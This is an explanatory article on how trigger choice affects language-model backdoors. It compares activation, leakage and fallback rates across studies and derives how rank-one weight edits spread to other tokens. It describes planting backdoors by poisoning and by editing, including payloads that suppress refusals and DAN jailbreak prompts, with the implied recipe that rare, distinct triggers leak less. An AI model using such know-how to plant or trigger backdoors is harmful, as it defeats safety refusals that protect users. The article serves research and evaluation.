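# How the choice of trigger affects a language-model backdoor: activation, leakage and stability

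## Backdoors, triggers and how they are measured

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden rule that changes the model's behaviour when the input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. The person who plants the backdoor chooses the new behaviour, called the payload, in advance. On other input, the model behaves as its users expect. Users who don't know the trigger will rarely type it by accident if it is an obscure Latin phrase, but they will often type it if it is a common word such as "the".

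Gaperon-8B, an open language model, has a backdoor that makes it switch from English to French when the text contains a certain Latin phrase. Without the phrase, it continues English text in English. The model acquired the backdoor during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses Gaperon-8B as a test bed because the backdoor's output is harmless and the switch to French is easy to measure.

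Stated formally, a backdoored model has two ways of answering and picks between them by looking for the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study on detecting backdoors, write the rule roughly as follows, where x is the input, y the output and T the trigger:

P(y | x) = P-target(y | x) if x contains T, and P-baseline(y | x) if it does not.

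Real backdoors only approximate this. The payload may fail to appear when T is present or appear when T is absent, and the baseline behaviour may differ from the model's behaviour before the backdoor was inserted. Each of these needs a separate measurement.

A trigger does not have to be a string of text. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that activate when someone fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples), and others triggered by fragments scattered across a conversation. Questions about length, frequency and meaning arise mainly for triggers made of fixed words.

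### Two ways of planting a backdoor

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied, among other things, a backdoor that data poisoning creates and that switches a model from English to German. Most of the training text was ordinary, but in a small part of it the trigger appeared and the text after it continued in German. Training rewards a model for predicting what comes next, so the model learned to expect German after the trigger and English elsewhere. The ordinary text matters too, because it teaches the model when not to produce the payload. If the trigger is a word that also appears in ordinary text, the two parts of the data give conflicting examples of what should follow it.

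Souly and colleagues found that the absolute number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. A comparison of two triggers should therefore use the same number of poisoned examples for each, or it will mix the effect of the trigger with the effect of that number.

Model editing skips this training and changes a small set of weights directly. The technique comes from research on correcting single facts, such as changing the host city a model gives for a particular Olympics from Tokyo to Paris. It treats one layer of the network as a lookup memory. A token arriving at the layer produces an internal activation, the key vector, and the layer returns a second vector that pushes the model towards some output. An edit changes the vector returned for one chosen key while changing those returned for a sample of other keys as little as possible. In a backdoor, the chosen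 key belongs to the trigger. This numerical constraint on the layer, rather than a large set of counterexamples, protects untriggered text, so the protection depends heavily on how distinct the trigger's key is from the keys of other words. *DualEdit* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several such methods on chat models.

### What a trigger looks like to a model

Language models read text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives the example of the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which one model's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens splits into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. Each of these tokens also appears in other text, and the colon is very common. Only the combination is rare, so the model has to combine information from four positions to recognise it,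 which it doesn't need to do when the trigger is a single token.

How common a trigger word is depends on the text in which it is counted. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports on three everyday words as triggers in a model trained on coding instructions. "Given" occurred in 23% of the clean instructions and "function" in 15%, but "please" in only 0.1%. Although "please" is common in general correspondence, in that dataset it was nearly as good a trigger as a rare string. A trigger that was rare in training may also become common in deployment, for example if users write more politely than the training instructions did.

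Triggers also differ in the meaning they already have for the model. Before anyone plants a backdoor, the model has seen "love" in many sentences and associated it with other words and topics. A string such as "cf" has fewer associations (though not none, since scholars use it to mean "compare"), while "the" serves a grammatical function almost everywhere and refers to nothing in particular. Jiang and colleagues tested one trigger of each kind, plus a long abstract phrase, and the results differed sharply.

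A trigger's length, frequency and meaning do not vary independently. A long phrase is nearly always rare as a whole. Replacing "cf" with "love" both raises the frequency and adds meaning, so comparing those two triggers alone cannot show which property caused a difference in results.

### Counting payloads

The activation rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Most papers call it the attack success rate (ASR). When the payload is a language switch, it is the percentage of outputs that change language when the prompt contains the trigger. The false activation rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the payload still appears. Papers call it ASR without trigger, false trigger rate or false positive rate.

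The same metric name can mean different things in different papers. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the false-positive rate is the share of clean prompts on which a detector raises an alarm, which is different from the false activation rate. "Clean accuracy" also varies in meaning. Souly and colleagues use it for the percentage of untriggered outputs in which the model does not switch language, so it equals 100% minus the false activation rate. Khilar uses it for the fraction of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly, which is about 0.88 for the models in that study. The remaining 0.12 is not the false activation rate, since a clean model also gets some questions wrong.

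A payload can also start and then stop, as when a model opens its reply in French and switches back to English after a sentence. The fallback rate is the share of outputs in which this happens. Jiang and colleagues needed this measure because their payload was compliance with requests that a chat model normally refuses, and edited models often began by agreeing and then declined. They counted outputs that open with an affirmative phrase and later contain a contrast or a refusal.

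Activation and fallback overlap, at least in the reported figures. When LLaMA-3.1-8B, a chat model from Meta, was edited with an older method called MEMIT, the activation rate on one test set was 74.29% and the fallback rate was 51.43%. These add up to about 126%, so if both refer to the same triggered prompts, at least a quarter of the outputs counted as both successes and fallbacks. In that case, a high activation rate alone doesn't prove that the payload lasted to the end of the reply.

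Finally, a utility score measures how well the model still does its ordinary work, usually by comparing its accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning before and after the backdoor is inserted. Souly and colleagues found differences of at most one percentage point on each of eight tests for a poisoned Pythia model. Jiang and colleagues averaged seven tests, which can hide a larger drop on a single test. Their edit lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's average by 1.92 points, but its score on a test of whether a sentence contains the answer to a question fell by 6 points. If the trigger is a common word such as "the", nearly every English test question contains it, so the utility score reflects both damage to the model and activation of the backdoor.

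### Subtracting what the clean model already does

Most of these numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how often a model with no backdoor produces the payload. For example, Jiang and colleagues used DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts, which internet users wrote to get chat models to ignore their safety restrictions. The payload is an answer where a refusal would be normal, but a model with no backdoor sometimes answers such prompts too.

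After the DualEdit procedure, LLaMA-2-7B showed the payload on 16.73% of DAN prompts without the trigger. Taken alone, that looks like a badly leaking backdoor. But the same model had shown the payload on 15.38% of them before the edit. The edit accounts for the difference:

16.73 − 15.38 = 1.35 percentage points of leakage.

The same subtraction applies to the triggered prompts. There the rate was 14.87% before the edit, when the trigger was just a meaningless addition to the prompt, and 81.28% after it:

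81.28 − 14.87 = 66.41 percentage points of activation.

The raw rate without the trigger overstates the leakage about twelvefold. Even the 1.35 points of leakage may be noise, because Jiang and colleagues report no margin of error for these rates. Their results for two other models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, are stranger.

| Model (DAN prompts) | With trigger, before and after the edit | Change | Without trigger, before and after the edit | Change |
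|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 14.87% → 81.28% | +66.41 | 15.38% → 16.73% | +1.35 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 30.92% → 88.07% | +57.15 | 33.55% → 20.45% | −13.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.51% → 75.42% | +63.91 | 30.95% → 18.29% | −12.66 |

On these two models, the payload became rarer on untriggered prompts. Jiang and colleagues describe the rates without the trigger as low and comparable to those of the unedited models, which is fair for LLaMA-2-7B but hard to accept where the rate fell by 13 points. These results show no leakage, but a false activation rate below the clean model's is evidence of a side effect, just as a higher rate would be.

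Qwen2.5-7B also shows why each condition needs its own baseline. Before any edit, when the model had no backdoor, adding the trigger string to the prompts cut its rate from 30.95% to 11.51%. Subtracting the untriggered baseline from the triggered result after the edit would give 44.47 points of activation, an underestimate of almost 20 points.

The idea of correcting for the clean model is older than the DualEdit experiments. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, proposed it for text classifiers, programs that sort sentences into categories such as positive and negative. Their measure, the attack success rate difference, is

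ASRD = |ASR(poisoned model) − ASR(clean model)|,

with both models tested on the same triggered inputs. Some attacks of the time used a writing style as the trigger, so that any sentence recast as poetry, say, was supposed to set off the backdoor. On a hate-speech dataset one such attack reached 90.04%, which looks formidable until one sees that a clean classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to 88.55% of the same sentences. The backdoor had contributed a point and a half. A conventional inserted trigger, tested on film reviews, scored 100% against 8.92% in the clean model.

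Part of the explanation is that rewriting a sentence can change its true category, which makes the "successful" label correct. Rewriting can also produce text so unlike the training data that any classifier would be prone to errors. The absolute value in the formula is a weakness if applied to untriggered inputs, because the 13-point drops in the table would then appear as 13 points of leakage.

Another correction uses only the backdoored model. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) counts a success only on examples that the model classified correctly before the trigger was added, which keeps its ordinary mistakes out of the activation rate. This does not show whether a clean model would also have misclassified those examples with the same words added. The choice of payload can also reduce the problem. Souly and colleagues argue for language switching partly because an abrupt,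 unprompted change of language is always abnormal and easy to score, whereas every chat model complies with dubious requests to some degree.

### What papers mean by leakage and stability

Jiang and colleagues use "trigger leakage" to mean that the payload appears on inputs without the trigger. Leakage is measured as the backdoored model's false activation rate minus the clean model's rate.

Other papers examine near misses, where the input contains part of the trigger or something resembling it. Bullwinkel and colleagues call triggers "fuzzy" when altered versions still work. Souly and colleagues measure near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs containing a similar but different phrase on which the model does not switch language. Ordinary test prompts are a poor check for this because they rarely contain part of a Latin trigger phrase or anything similar. In one set of poisoned Pythia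 models, near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat while clean accuracy did not change, so a test without similar phrases would have missed the loss of precision.

Bullwinkel and colleagues use "leak" in a third sense when they write that backdoored models "leak" their poisoning data. They mean that the model, suitably prompted, writes out examples from its own training with the trigger included. Trigger disclosure is a clearer name for this. The trigger appears in the output without having been in the input, which helps whoever is looking for the backdoor.

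"Stability" also has several meanings. Jiang and colleagues call an activation stable if the payload lasts through the whole output, which a low fallback rate indicates, but they also call a model's general capability score stable when it barely changes. Other researchers study persistence, the survival of the backdoor through later training. Souly and colleagues continued to train several poisoned models on clean text. All the models started with activation rates near 100%, but the rates fell at different speeds. One model's rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 further steps, so a single number can't fully describe persistence, and a high activation rate right after the backdoor is planted doesn't predict it.

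The remaining sense of stability concerns the rest of the model. Its opposite is global disruption, a change in behaviour on all or most inputs, with or without the trigger. A backdoor can be stable in one of these senses and unstable in another. Of the five editing methods that Jiang and colleagues compared, DualEdit gave LLaMA-3.1-8B the lowest fallback rate on the DAN prompts (28.40%), but the same model's behaviour on untriggered prompts had shifted by 13 points.

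## Four kinds of trigger compared in edited chat models

Jiang and colleagues use the trigger "cf" in all the example replies they print, and apparently also for the DualEdit rates quoted above. In an appendix, they compare "cf" with three other triggers: "love", "the" and the phrase "Ineffable Intrinsic Epiphany". The backdoor is again meant to make the model comply with harmful requests.

Jiang and colleagues show the values only in a chart and describe them in words in the text. "cf" performed best, with a high activation rate, a very low false activation rate and a relatively low fallback rate. "Love" could also reach a high activation rate, but its false activation rate was substantially higher, which they read as a risk of trigger leakage. They do not comment on its fallback rate. With "the", the activation and false activation rates could both become "exceedingly high", often with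 a high fallback rate. They conclude that this edit compromised the model's behaviour in general and did not produce a controlled backdoor. The long phrase activated the backdoor noticeably less often than "cf" and had a higher fallback rate, while its false activation rate "might remain low".

These descriptions are about types of trigger, but each type is represented by only one trigger. The text also doesn't specify the model, prompt set or number of runs used for the comparison. Elsewhere in the paper, Jiang and colleagues tested five chat models on three prompt sets, and the choice among them matters a good deal. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, DualEdit reached an activation rate of 88.07% on the DAN prompts but only 59.12% on Misuse, a set of requests for dangerous or illegal help. This 29-point gap between prompt sets could easily hide a difference between two triggers or be mistaken for one.

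### A second comparison, with numbers

Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, ran a similar comparison with another editing method, SteerEdit, and the same payload. They used one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and one prompt set, 288 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. A second language model graded each reply on whether it refused and how convincing and specific it was. Yin and colleagues report means over five runs with different random seeds, but no spread.

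They kept "cf" and the long phrase, added a second meaningless string, "ek", and used "here" as the ordinary word. The difference column below is the first rate minus the second.

| Trigger | Payload with trigger | Payload without trigger | Difference | Fallback rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cf | 53.5% | 2.3% | 51.2 | 2.8% |
| ek | 53.0% | 2.8% | 50.2 | 3.0% |
| here | 65.9% | 61.3% | 4.6 | 1.5% |
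| Ineffable Intrinsic Epiphany | 28.8% | 1.0% | 27.8 | 20.4% |

The unedited model complied with 1.4% of the same requests without a trigger. Without their triggers, the edited models complied more often than this, by 0.9 percentage points for "cf", 1.4 for "ek" and 59.9 for "here", except that the long-phrase model complied 0.4 points less often.

How far to trust these gaps depends partly on the number of prompts. If the 288 requests are treated as a random sample, the standard error of the "cf" activation rate is

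√(0.535 × 0.465 / 288) ≈ 0.029,

or about 3 points. Averaging five runs smooths out the randomness in the model's replies, but it can't correct for an unusual selection of prompts. The half-point gap between "cf" and "ek" therefore means nothing, and neither do the small differences in leakage among "cf", "ek" and the long phrase. The gap of 24.7 points between "cf" and the long phrase is about six times its own standard error.

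"ek" is the only second example of any trigger type in either study. It behaves almost exactly like "cf", which is modest evidence that the result comes from using a short, meaningless string and not from the particular letters "cf".

The result for the long phrase is more interesting than its low activation rate suggests. Yin and colleagues calculate the fallback rate by taking the share of replies that open with a stock phrase of agreement and subtracting the activation rate. Adding the two published figures back together gives the share of replies that opened with agreement:

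- "cf": 53.5 + 2.8 = 56.3%
- the long phrase: 28.8 + 20.4 = 49.2%

The long phrase started the payload almost as often as "cf" did. Only about 7 of the 24.7 points between their activation rates come from replies that never opened with agreement, and the other 17.6 come from replies that opened with agreement but then did not comply. The split is approximate, because a reply can comply without using any of the stock phrases, and such replies offset some of the failures in the subtraction. Still, it is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the edited model mostly fails to detect a long trigger. The higher fallback rate that Jiang and colleagues describe for the same phrase is also evidence against it, although they count fallbacks differently.

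### Why a high activation rate can mean a broken model

The trigger "here" has the highest activation rate of the four in the table. But adding it to a harmful request raises the edited model's compliance rate by only 4.6 points, because the model already complies with 61.3% of harmful requests without it.

Suppose the payload were a switch from English to French, and the model answered in French on 90% of prompts with the trigger and 85% of prompts without it. The 90% activation rate would be accurate, but the trigger would make almost no difference because the model now mostly writes French. Any payload that has become probable on every input will have a high activation rate.

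Yin and colleagues also report an extreme case, in which the same Llama-3-8B has its refusals suppressed on all inputs and so has no backdoor. This model complied with 85.8% of the StrongREJECT requests when they contained the trigger string and 82.0% when they did not. It would look like a stronger backdoor than SteerEdit with "cf" if judged only by the first number. The "here" model shows the same pattern at lower rates, as did a "cf" model after Yin and colleagues removed the constraint that protects untriggered text from the edit.

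A high fallback rate makes global disruption a more plausible diagnosis. If many of the French replies drifted back into English, both with and without the trigger, one would conclude that the edit had disrupted the model's choice of language in general. Jiang and colleagues describe roughly this pattern for the trigger "the". The model often starts to comply whether or not the trigger is present, and its refusal training often takes effect again partway through the reply. A strong backdoor would produce the payload only when the trigger is present and sustain it throughout the reply.

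However, the fallback rate is weaker evidence than the false activation rate. Jiang and colleagues report fallback rates between 75% and 98% for unedited models, but ordinary chat models are unlikely to begin by agreeing to that many harmful requests and then change course. For LLaMA-2-7B on the DAN prompts, the unedited model's fallback rate (84.62%) and its compliance rate without the trigger (15.38%) add up to exactly 100%. The scoring probably counted every plain refusal as a fallback, at least for that model. If so, part of the high fallback rate for "the" could be ordinary refusals.

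The two studies' results also differ on this measure. "The" often had a high fallback rate, but "here", which leaked heavily, had the lowest in its table at 1.5%. The studies used different trigger words, editing methods and ways of counting. "Here are" is also one of the stock openings that Yin and colleagues look for when they calculate the fallback rate. An edit built around "here" might change how often the model writes that opening, which would change the fallback rate without affecting how long the payload lasts. The case for global disruption therefore rests mainly on the false activation rate.

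All the test prompts are requests that the model should refuse, so a high rate shows that refusals have broken down, but not whether the model has become worse at arithmetic or reading. On three tests of ordinary ability, the model with suppressed refusals kept an average of 56% of the original model's scores. Neither study reports such scores separately for each trigger, so we can't tell whether "the" or "here" caused similar damage.

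### When the prompt already contains the trigger

In both studies, "without trigger" seems to mean only that the experimenters did not add the trigger, so the prompt may already have contained it. This matters for "the" but not for "cf", because hardly any request contains "cf" by chance. If a prompt already includes "the" and the payload appears, the backdoor has worked as designed, and counting the result as leakage is a mistake.

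How serious this is for "the" depends on the test prompts, and Jiang and colleagues do not say which ones they used for this comparison. One of their three prompt sets, Do-Not-Answer, consists largely of short questions, many under ten words, and none of the three example prompts they print contains "the". A fair number of test prompts may therefore have lacked the word. However, the model also processes text outside the user's prompt. Many chat models receive a fixed block of instructions before the prompt, and every model processes its own reply as it generates it. Most English replies contain "the" within a sentence or two, and the edited layer processes that word like any other.

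For "here", the published rates allow a rough test. Let q be the share of the 288 requests that already contain the word. Suppose that the backdoor works perfectly, so that those requests set off the payload as often as requests with an added trigger (65.9%), and all the others get the clean model's rate (1.4%). To produce the observed 61.3%, q must satisfy

65.9q + 1.4(1 − q) = 61.3,

which gives q ≈ 0.93. About 267 of the 288 requests would have to contain the word "here", which is not credible for a list of requests for harmful information. The required share rises further if a word in the middle of a sentence works less well than one at the edge of the prompt, as Jiang and colleagues found for DualEdit. Unless some fixed text around every prompt happened to include "here", most of what Yin and colleagues measured must be real leakage.

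The same calculation can't be done for "the" without the underlying values, and it might give the opposite answer. Sorting the untriggered prompts by whether they contain "the" and comparing the payload's rate in each group would settle the question with little effort, but neither study reports this split. If the payload appeared only in the group that contains the word, the backdoor would be precise, but ordinary prompts would expose it. Requests for harmful help seldom contain "love", so that trigger's higher false activation rate is better evidence of leakage in the strict sense.

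### The same trigger in two laboratories

Yin and colleagues also reran DualEdit on LLaMA-2-7B to compare it with their own method. They used the original trigger, "cf", and three of their prompt sets have the same names as those in the original work. Comparing the two sets of results shows how much the measured leakage varies when the trigger stays the same. The table shows how often the payload appeared without the trigger, before and after the edit.

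| Prompt set | Jiang and colleagues | Change | Yin and colleagues | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 15.38% → 16.73% | +1.35 | 28.7% → 38.7% | +10.0 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 4.66% → 4.82% | +0.16 | 11.2% → 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Misuse | 14.51% → 4.61% | −9.90 | 6.1% → 13.6% | +7.5 |

"cf" hardly leaks in the first measurements, and the edited model refuses more on Misuse than the original did. In the second, the same trigger leaks by 7.5 to 10 points on every set. The two teams used different automatic graders, which may explain why even the unedited model's rates differ. Subtracting the baseline should remove much of that difference, but the changes still differ by up to 17 points. Each team also had a reason to hope for its own result, since one was presenting DualEdit and the other was trying to beat it.

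Leakage also depends on the prompt set. On StrongREJECT, Yin and colleagues found that DualEdit with "cf" leaked by 1.1 points on the same model. With their own method and Llama-3-8B, "cf" leaked by 0.9 points on StrongREJECT but by 7.6 on Do-Not-Answer. Their comparison of triggers uses only StrongREJECT, which they sensibly preferred because unedited models comply with very few of its requests, leaving room for differences to show. But the low leakage of "cf", "ek" and the long phrase in that comparison may not extend to other prompts. The 59.9-point leakage for "here" is far too large for a change of grader or prompt set to explain. The verbal description of the gap between "love" and "cf" doesn't show whether it is also that large.

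### Properties that change together

The long phrase differs from "cf" in length, meaning and rarity, so the results fit equally well with long triggers being weaker and with abstract, meaningful triggers being weaker. Either study could have separated these properties by testing a few more triggers, such as a single rare word with a clear meaning or a string of several meaningless tokens. Rarity is the least likely cause, because the success of "cf" is usually attributed to its rarity. The editing method may also contribute, because it ties the payload to the activation at one token position and so may suit a one-token trigger better than a phrase. The result may not hold for backdoors planted by training, which exposes the model to the whole phrase many times.

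Frequency alone could explain the results for both "love" and "the". Jiang and colleagues attribute the leakage of "love" to its meaning and the wider damage from "the" to its frequency, but "love" is also far more frequent than "cf", so it could be a milder case of the same effect. Yin and colleagues do not try to separate meaning from frequency and refer to "semantically ordinary or highly frequent tokens" together. "Here" doesn't help to decide between the two explanations because it is a common word with a vague meaning.

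*Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) compared five ordinary words as backdoor triggers for a smoking-related payload in LIQUID, a model that handles both text and images. The words ranged from "tobacco", which is closely related to the payload, through "rebel", "cool" and "break" to "pillow", which is unrelated. The activation rate was 66.8% for "tobacco", 65.1% for "cool" and 66.2% for "pillow", so how closely the trigger's meaning related to the payload made no visible difference.

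The payload appeared on 0.0% of clean inputs for all five words. "Pillow" and "tobacco" are as meaningful as "love", so having a meaning is not enough to make a trigger leak. The comparison with the chat models is loose because the payload, the model and the way of planting the backdoor all differ. Unlike compliance, this payload also rarely appears unprompted. Still, the result rules out the general claim that ordinary words make leaky triggers. Leakage may depend more on how the backdoor was planted and how often the word appears in the inputs than on the word itself.

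## How a weight edit spreads from the trigger to other text

When someone plants a backdoor by model editing, every other token receives a share of the trigger's change inside the edited layer. A short calculation gives this share, which depends on how much the token's key vector overlaps with the trigger's and on how the editing method protects ordinary text.

### The feed-forward layer as a memory

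Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. The feed-forward part multiplies the token's internal state by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to get the key vector k, which is usually about four times as long as the state. The layer then multiplies k by a second matrix, W, and adds Wk to the token's state.

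*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that these two matrices work as a memory. The first holds many small pattern detectors, and the second stores the tokens that tend to follow each detector's pattern.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated the whole vector k as one key and the whole product Wk as the value it retrieves. To find where a model recalls a fact, they gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", disturbed its representation of the subject, and restored parts of the original computation to see which brought back answers such as "Seattle". Restoring feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, while restoring attention at the same token raised it by only 1.6.

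ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) inserts a new fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris, by editing the weights of one feed-forward layer to change its output at the last token of the subject. A backdoor edit does the same with the trigger in place of the subject.

### What the edit adds to every other input

Suppose the payload is a switch from English to French. Let k∗ be the trigger's key and v∗ an output that makes the model continue in French. Before the edit, the layer returns Wk∗ for the trigger. The edit needs a new matrix Ŵ that returns v∗ for k∗ and keeps the sum of squared changes to the outputs for ordinary keys as small as possible. The solution is

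Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).

The matrix C is the average of kkᵀ over the keys k of many tokens of ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. Its inverse, C⁻¹, gives little weight to directions in which ordinary keys are large and a lot of weight to directions in which they are small. The added term is called "rank-one" because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

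Now take any other token, with key k. The edit changes the layer's output for that token by

Ŵk − Wk = Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk = (v∗ − Wk∗) × s(k),

where

s(k) = (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).

The factor v∗ − Wk∗ is the full change intended for the trigger, and the number s(k) scales it. The trigger itself has s = 1. A token with s = 0 keeps its old output, one with s = 0.5 gets half the change towards French, and one with a negative s gets a change in the opposite direction.

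All these changes lie along one line, so leakage at the edited layer is a scaled version of the payload rather than random damage. The ratio doesn't contain v∗, so for a given trigger key and C, the payload determines what spreads but not how widely.

The dose alone does not determine the false activation rate. Later layers are nonlinear, so half of the full push towards French may have no visible effect on a prompt where English output is very likely. But a prompt contains many tokens, each with its own s, and later attention layers may combine their effects.

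Jiang and colleagues use the same update in DualEdit and differ mainly in how they choose v∗, so the ratio applies to their edits too. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the ratio while studying why models break down after many successive edits. They interpret it as overlap in a "whitened" space, which rescales all keys so that those from ordinary text vary equally in every direction. The ratio is then the dot product of the two rescaled keys divided by the squared length of the trigger's rescaled key.

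### A two-dimensional example

Real keys have thousands of components, but two are enough to show the effect. Let C = diag(100, 1), so ordinary keys are typically about 10 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Suppose an ordinary token has the key (8, 0.5).

If the trigger is a common word with key (10, 1), which points mostly in the same direction as ordinary keys, then

s = (10 × 8/100 + 1 × 0.5) / (10²/100 + 1²) = 1.3 / 2 = 0.65.

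If the trigger is a rare string with key (1, 3), then

s = (1 × 8/100 + 3 × 0.5) / (1²/100 + 3²) = 1.58 / 9.01 ≈ 0.18.

The same ordinary token receives 65% of the push towards French in one model and 18% in the other.

This doesn't depend on a lucky choice of ordinary token. The average of s(k)² over the text that C summarises is

k∗ᵀC⁻¹CC⁻¹k∗ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)² = 1 / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).

The typical size of s is the square root of this, about 0.71 for the common word and 0.33 for the rare string. The quantity k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗ measures how far the trigger's key stands out from ordinary keys. The larger this quantity is, the less the edit spreads.

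The frequency of the trigger word enters the formula only through C. A rare word would leak if its key resembled those of common words, while a frequent word whose key had nothing in common with other keys would not affect other words, although each of its own many occurrences would activate the backdoor. We can't tell from the formula whether "love" leaked more than "cf" because of its frequency or its meaning, since either could make its key resemble others. The keys in the example are invented, and neither Jiang and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues report how much the keys of the triggers they compared overlap with ordinary keys.

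### Overlap between real keys

Hu and colleagues calculated the ratio for every pair among 128 pieces of knowledge in models from several families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. Most values were close to 0, and closer in larger models, but a few were very high. In the first layer of four models, "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" had a ratio above 0.95, and in GPT-J it was 1.00. Editing that layer to make French one man's native language would also make it the other's. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had a ratio of 1.00 in GPT-J.

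Hu and colleagues explain these cases by the close relation between the two subjects. The spelling suggests a simpler explanation, because the two names in each pair end in the same characters and may share a last token. GPT-J runs attention and the feed-forward part in parallel, so in its first layer the feed-forward part receives only the current token. If the key comes from the last token, as in ROME, two names that share that token have identical keys in that layer, and the ratio must be exactly 1.

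If that is right, a trigger's last token matters a great deal when the edit is in an early layer. Khilar's trigger "Quartz ledger:" ends in a colon, so an edit at its last token in GPT-J's first layer would apply in full to every colon. In the middle layers, where Meng and colleagues located factual recall, attention has already added information from the preceding words to the colon's representation, which should help distinguish the trigger's colon from others.

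Tests on unrelated text can miss this kind of spread. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL with ROME, its accuracy on randomly chosen other facts stayed at 24.2%. They also tested prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the original answer was still correct. The share of these prompts on which the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the newly inserted one fell slightly, from 78.1% to 75.4% in GPT-2 XL and from 83.0% to 78.9% in GPT-J. Souly and colleagues' near-trigger tests on poisoned models address the same problem.

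Researchers disagree about whether edits need C at all. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found that the keys of different subjects in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.04 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). They conclude that an edit to one subject would barely affect another even without C, and replace C with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. Hu and colleagues compared keys in the last layer of two Llama 3 models and found that they tended towards right angles only after whitening. The two studies used different models and layers, so both findings may be correct.

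In the two-dimensional example, C makes a large difference. With the identity matrix in its place, the rare trigger gives

s = (1 × 8 + 3 × 0.5) / (1² + 3²) = 0.95

instead of 0.18. The ordinary key is so long in the first direction that even the rare trigger's small component there produces a large overlap. Liu and colleagues measured keys of named subjects, and whether their result extends to a trigger such as "cf" is a separate matter, on which SteerEdit provides some evidence.

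### When the trigger's own key varies

Attention mixes earlier tokens into the trigger's state, so the trigger has a slightly different key in every prompt. ROME and DualEdit deal with this by averaging the key over several texts and using the average as k∗. An individual occurrence can then receive more or less than the full change. If the average key is (1, 3) and one occurrence has the key (1, 1), that occurrence gets

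s = (1 × 1/100 + 3 × 1) / 9.01 ≈ 0.33,

a third of the intended push. An occurrence with key (1, 5) gets 1.67 times the push.

Because s is linear in k, the doses average exactly 1 over the texts that went into k∗. But a surplus in one prompt doesn't make up for a shortage in another. A dose of 1.67 yields one French reply, just as a dose of 1 would, while a dose of 0.33 may leave the reply in English. A trigger with a variable key could therefore have a low activation rate even if the edit is exactly right on average.

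A variable key might explain why the phrase "Ineffable Intrinsic Epiphany" activates the backdoor weakly, but neither Jiang and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues measured how much its key varies. A phrase may not even have a more variable key than a short string. The last token of the phrase always follows the same words, so its key might be steadier than that of "cf", whose neighbouring words all change.

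Other editing research shows that a mismatch between keys can make an edit fail. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, studied facts whose subject comes at the very start of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the first token has an unusual key because no text precedes it. When the edit used a key averaged over texts with words before the subject, but the test prompt began with the subject, the edit succeeded in only 5.19% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 30.59% in GPT-J, compared with a usual rate above 90%. Adding random text before the test prompts raised both figures to 100%. Llama models mostly avoid this problem because their tokenisers insert a start marker before the text.

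The original ROME code turned the same mismatch into global disruption because it used the averaged key in one part of the formula and the key without preceding text in another. For the affected subjects in GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 instead of the normal 9.60, which made the weight change enormous. Yang and colleagues found that a single such edit could raise the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 68.77 to 26,084.66. Nearly all the subjects involved were single words at the start of a prompt, and the damage came from that position and the arithmetic of the edit, not from what the words meant.

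Milder changes of context also have an effect. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports that the text before a subject affects both its key and its value, and that editing with MEMIT makes the values differ more across contexts. The formula for s(k) suggests such an increase, since occurrences with different keys receive different doses.

Liu and colleagues compared the key of the same subject in a statement, a question and an instruction, and found average cosine similarities between 0.88 and 0.92. Keys this similar can still get very different amounts of the change. In the example, (1, 3) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.89, but (1, 1) gets only a third of the change. Much of that loss arises because (1, 1) is shorter, and cosine similarity does not measure length. If the two keys were equally long, (1, 1) would get about 75%.

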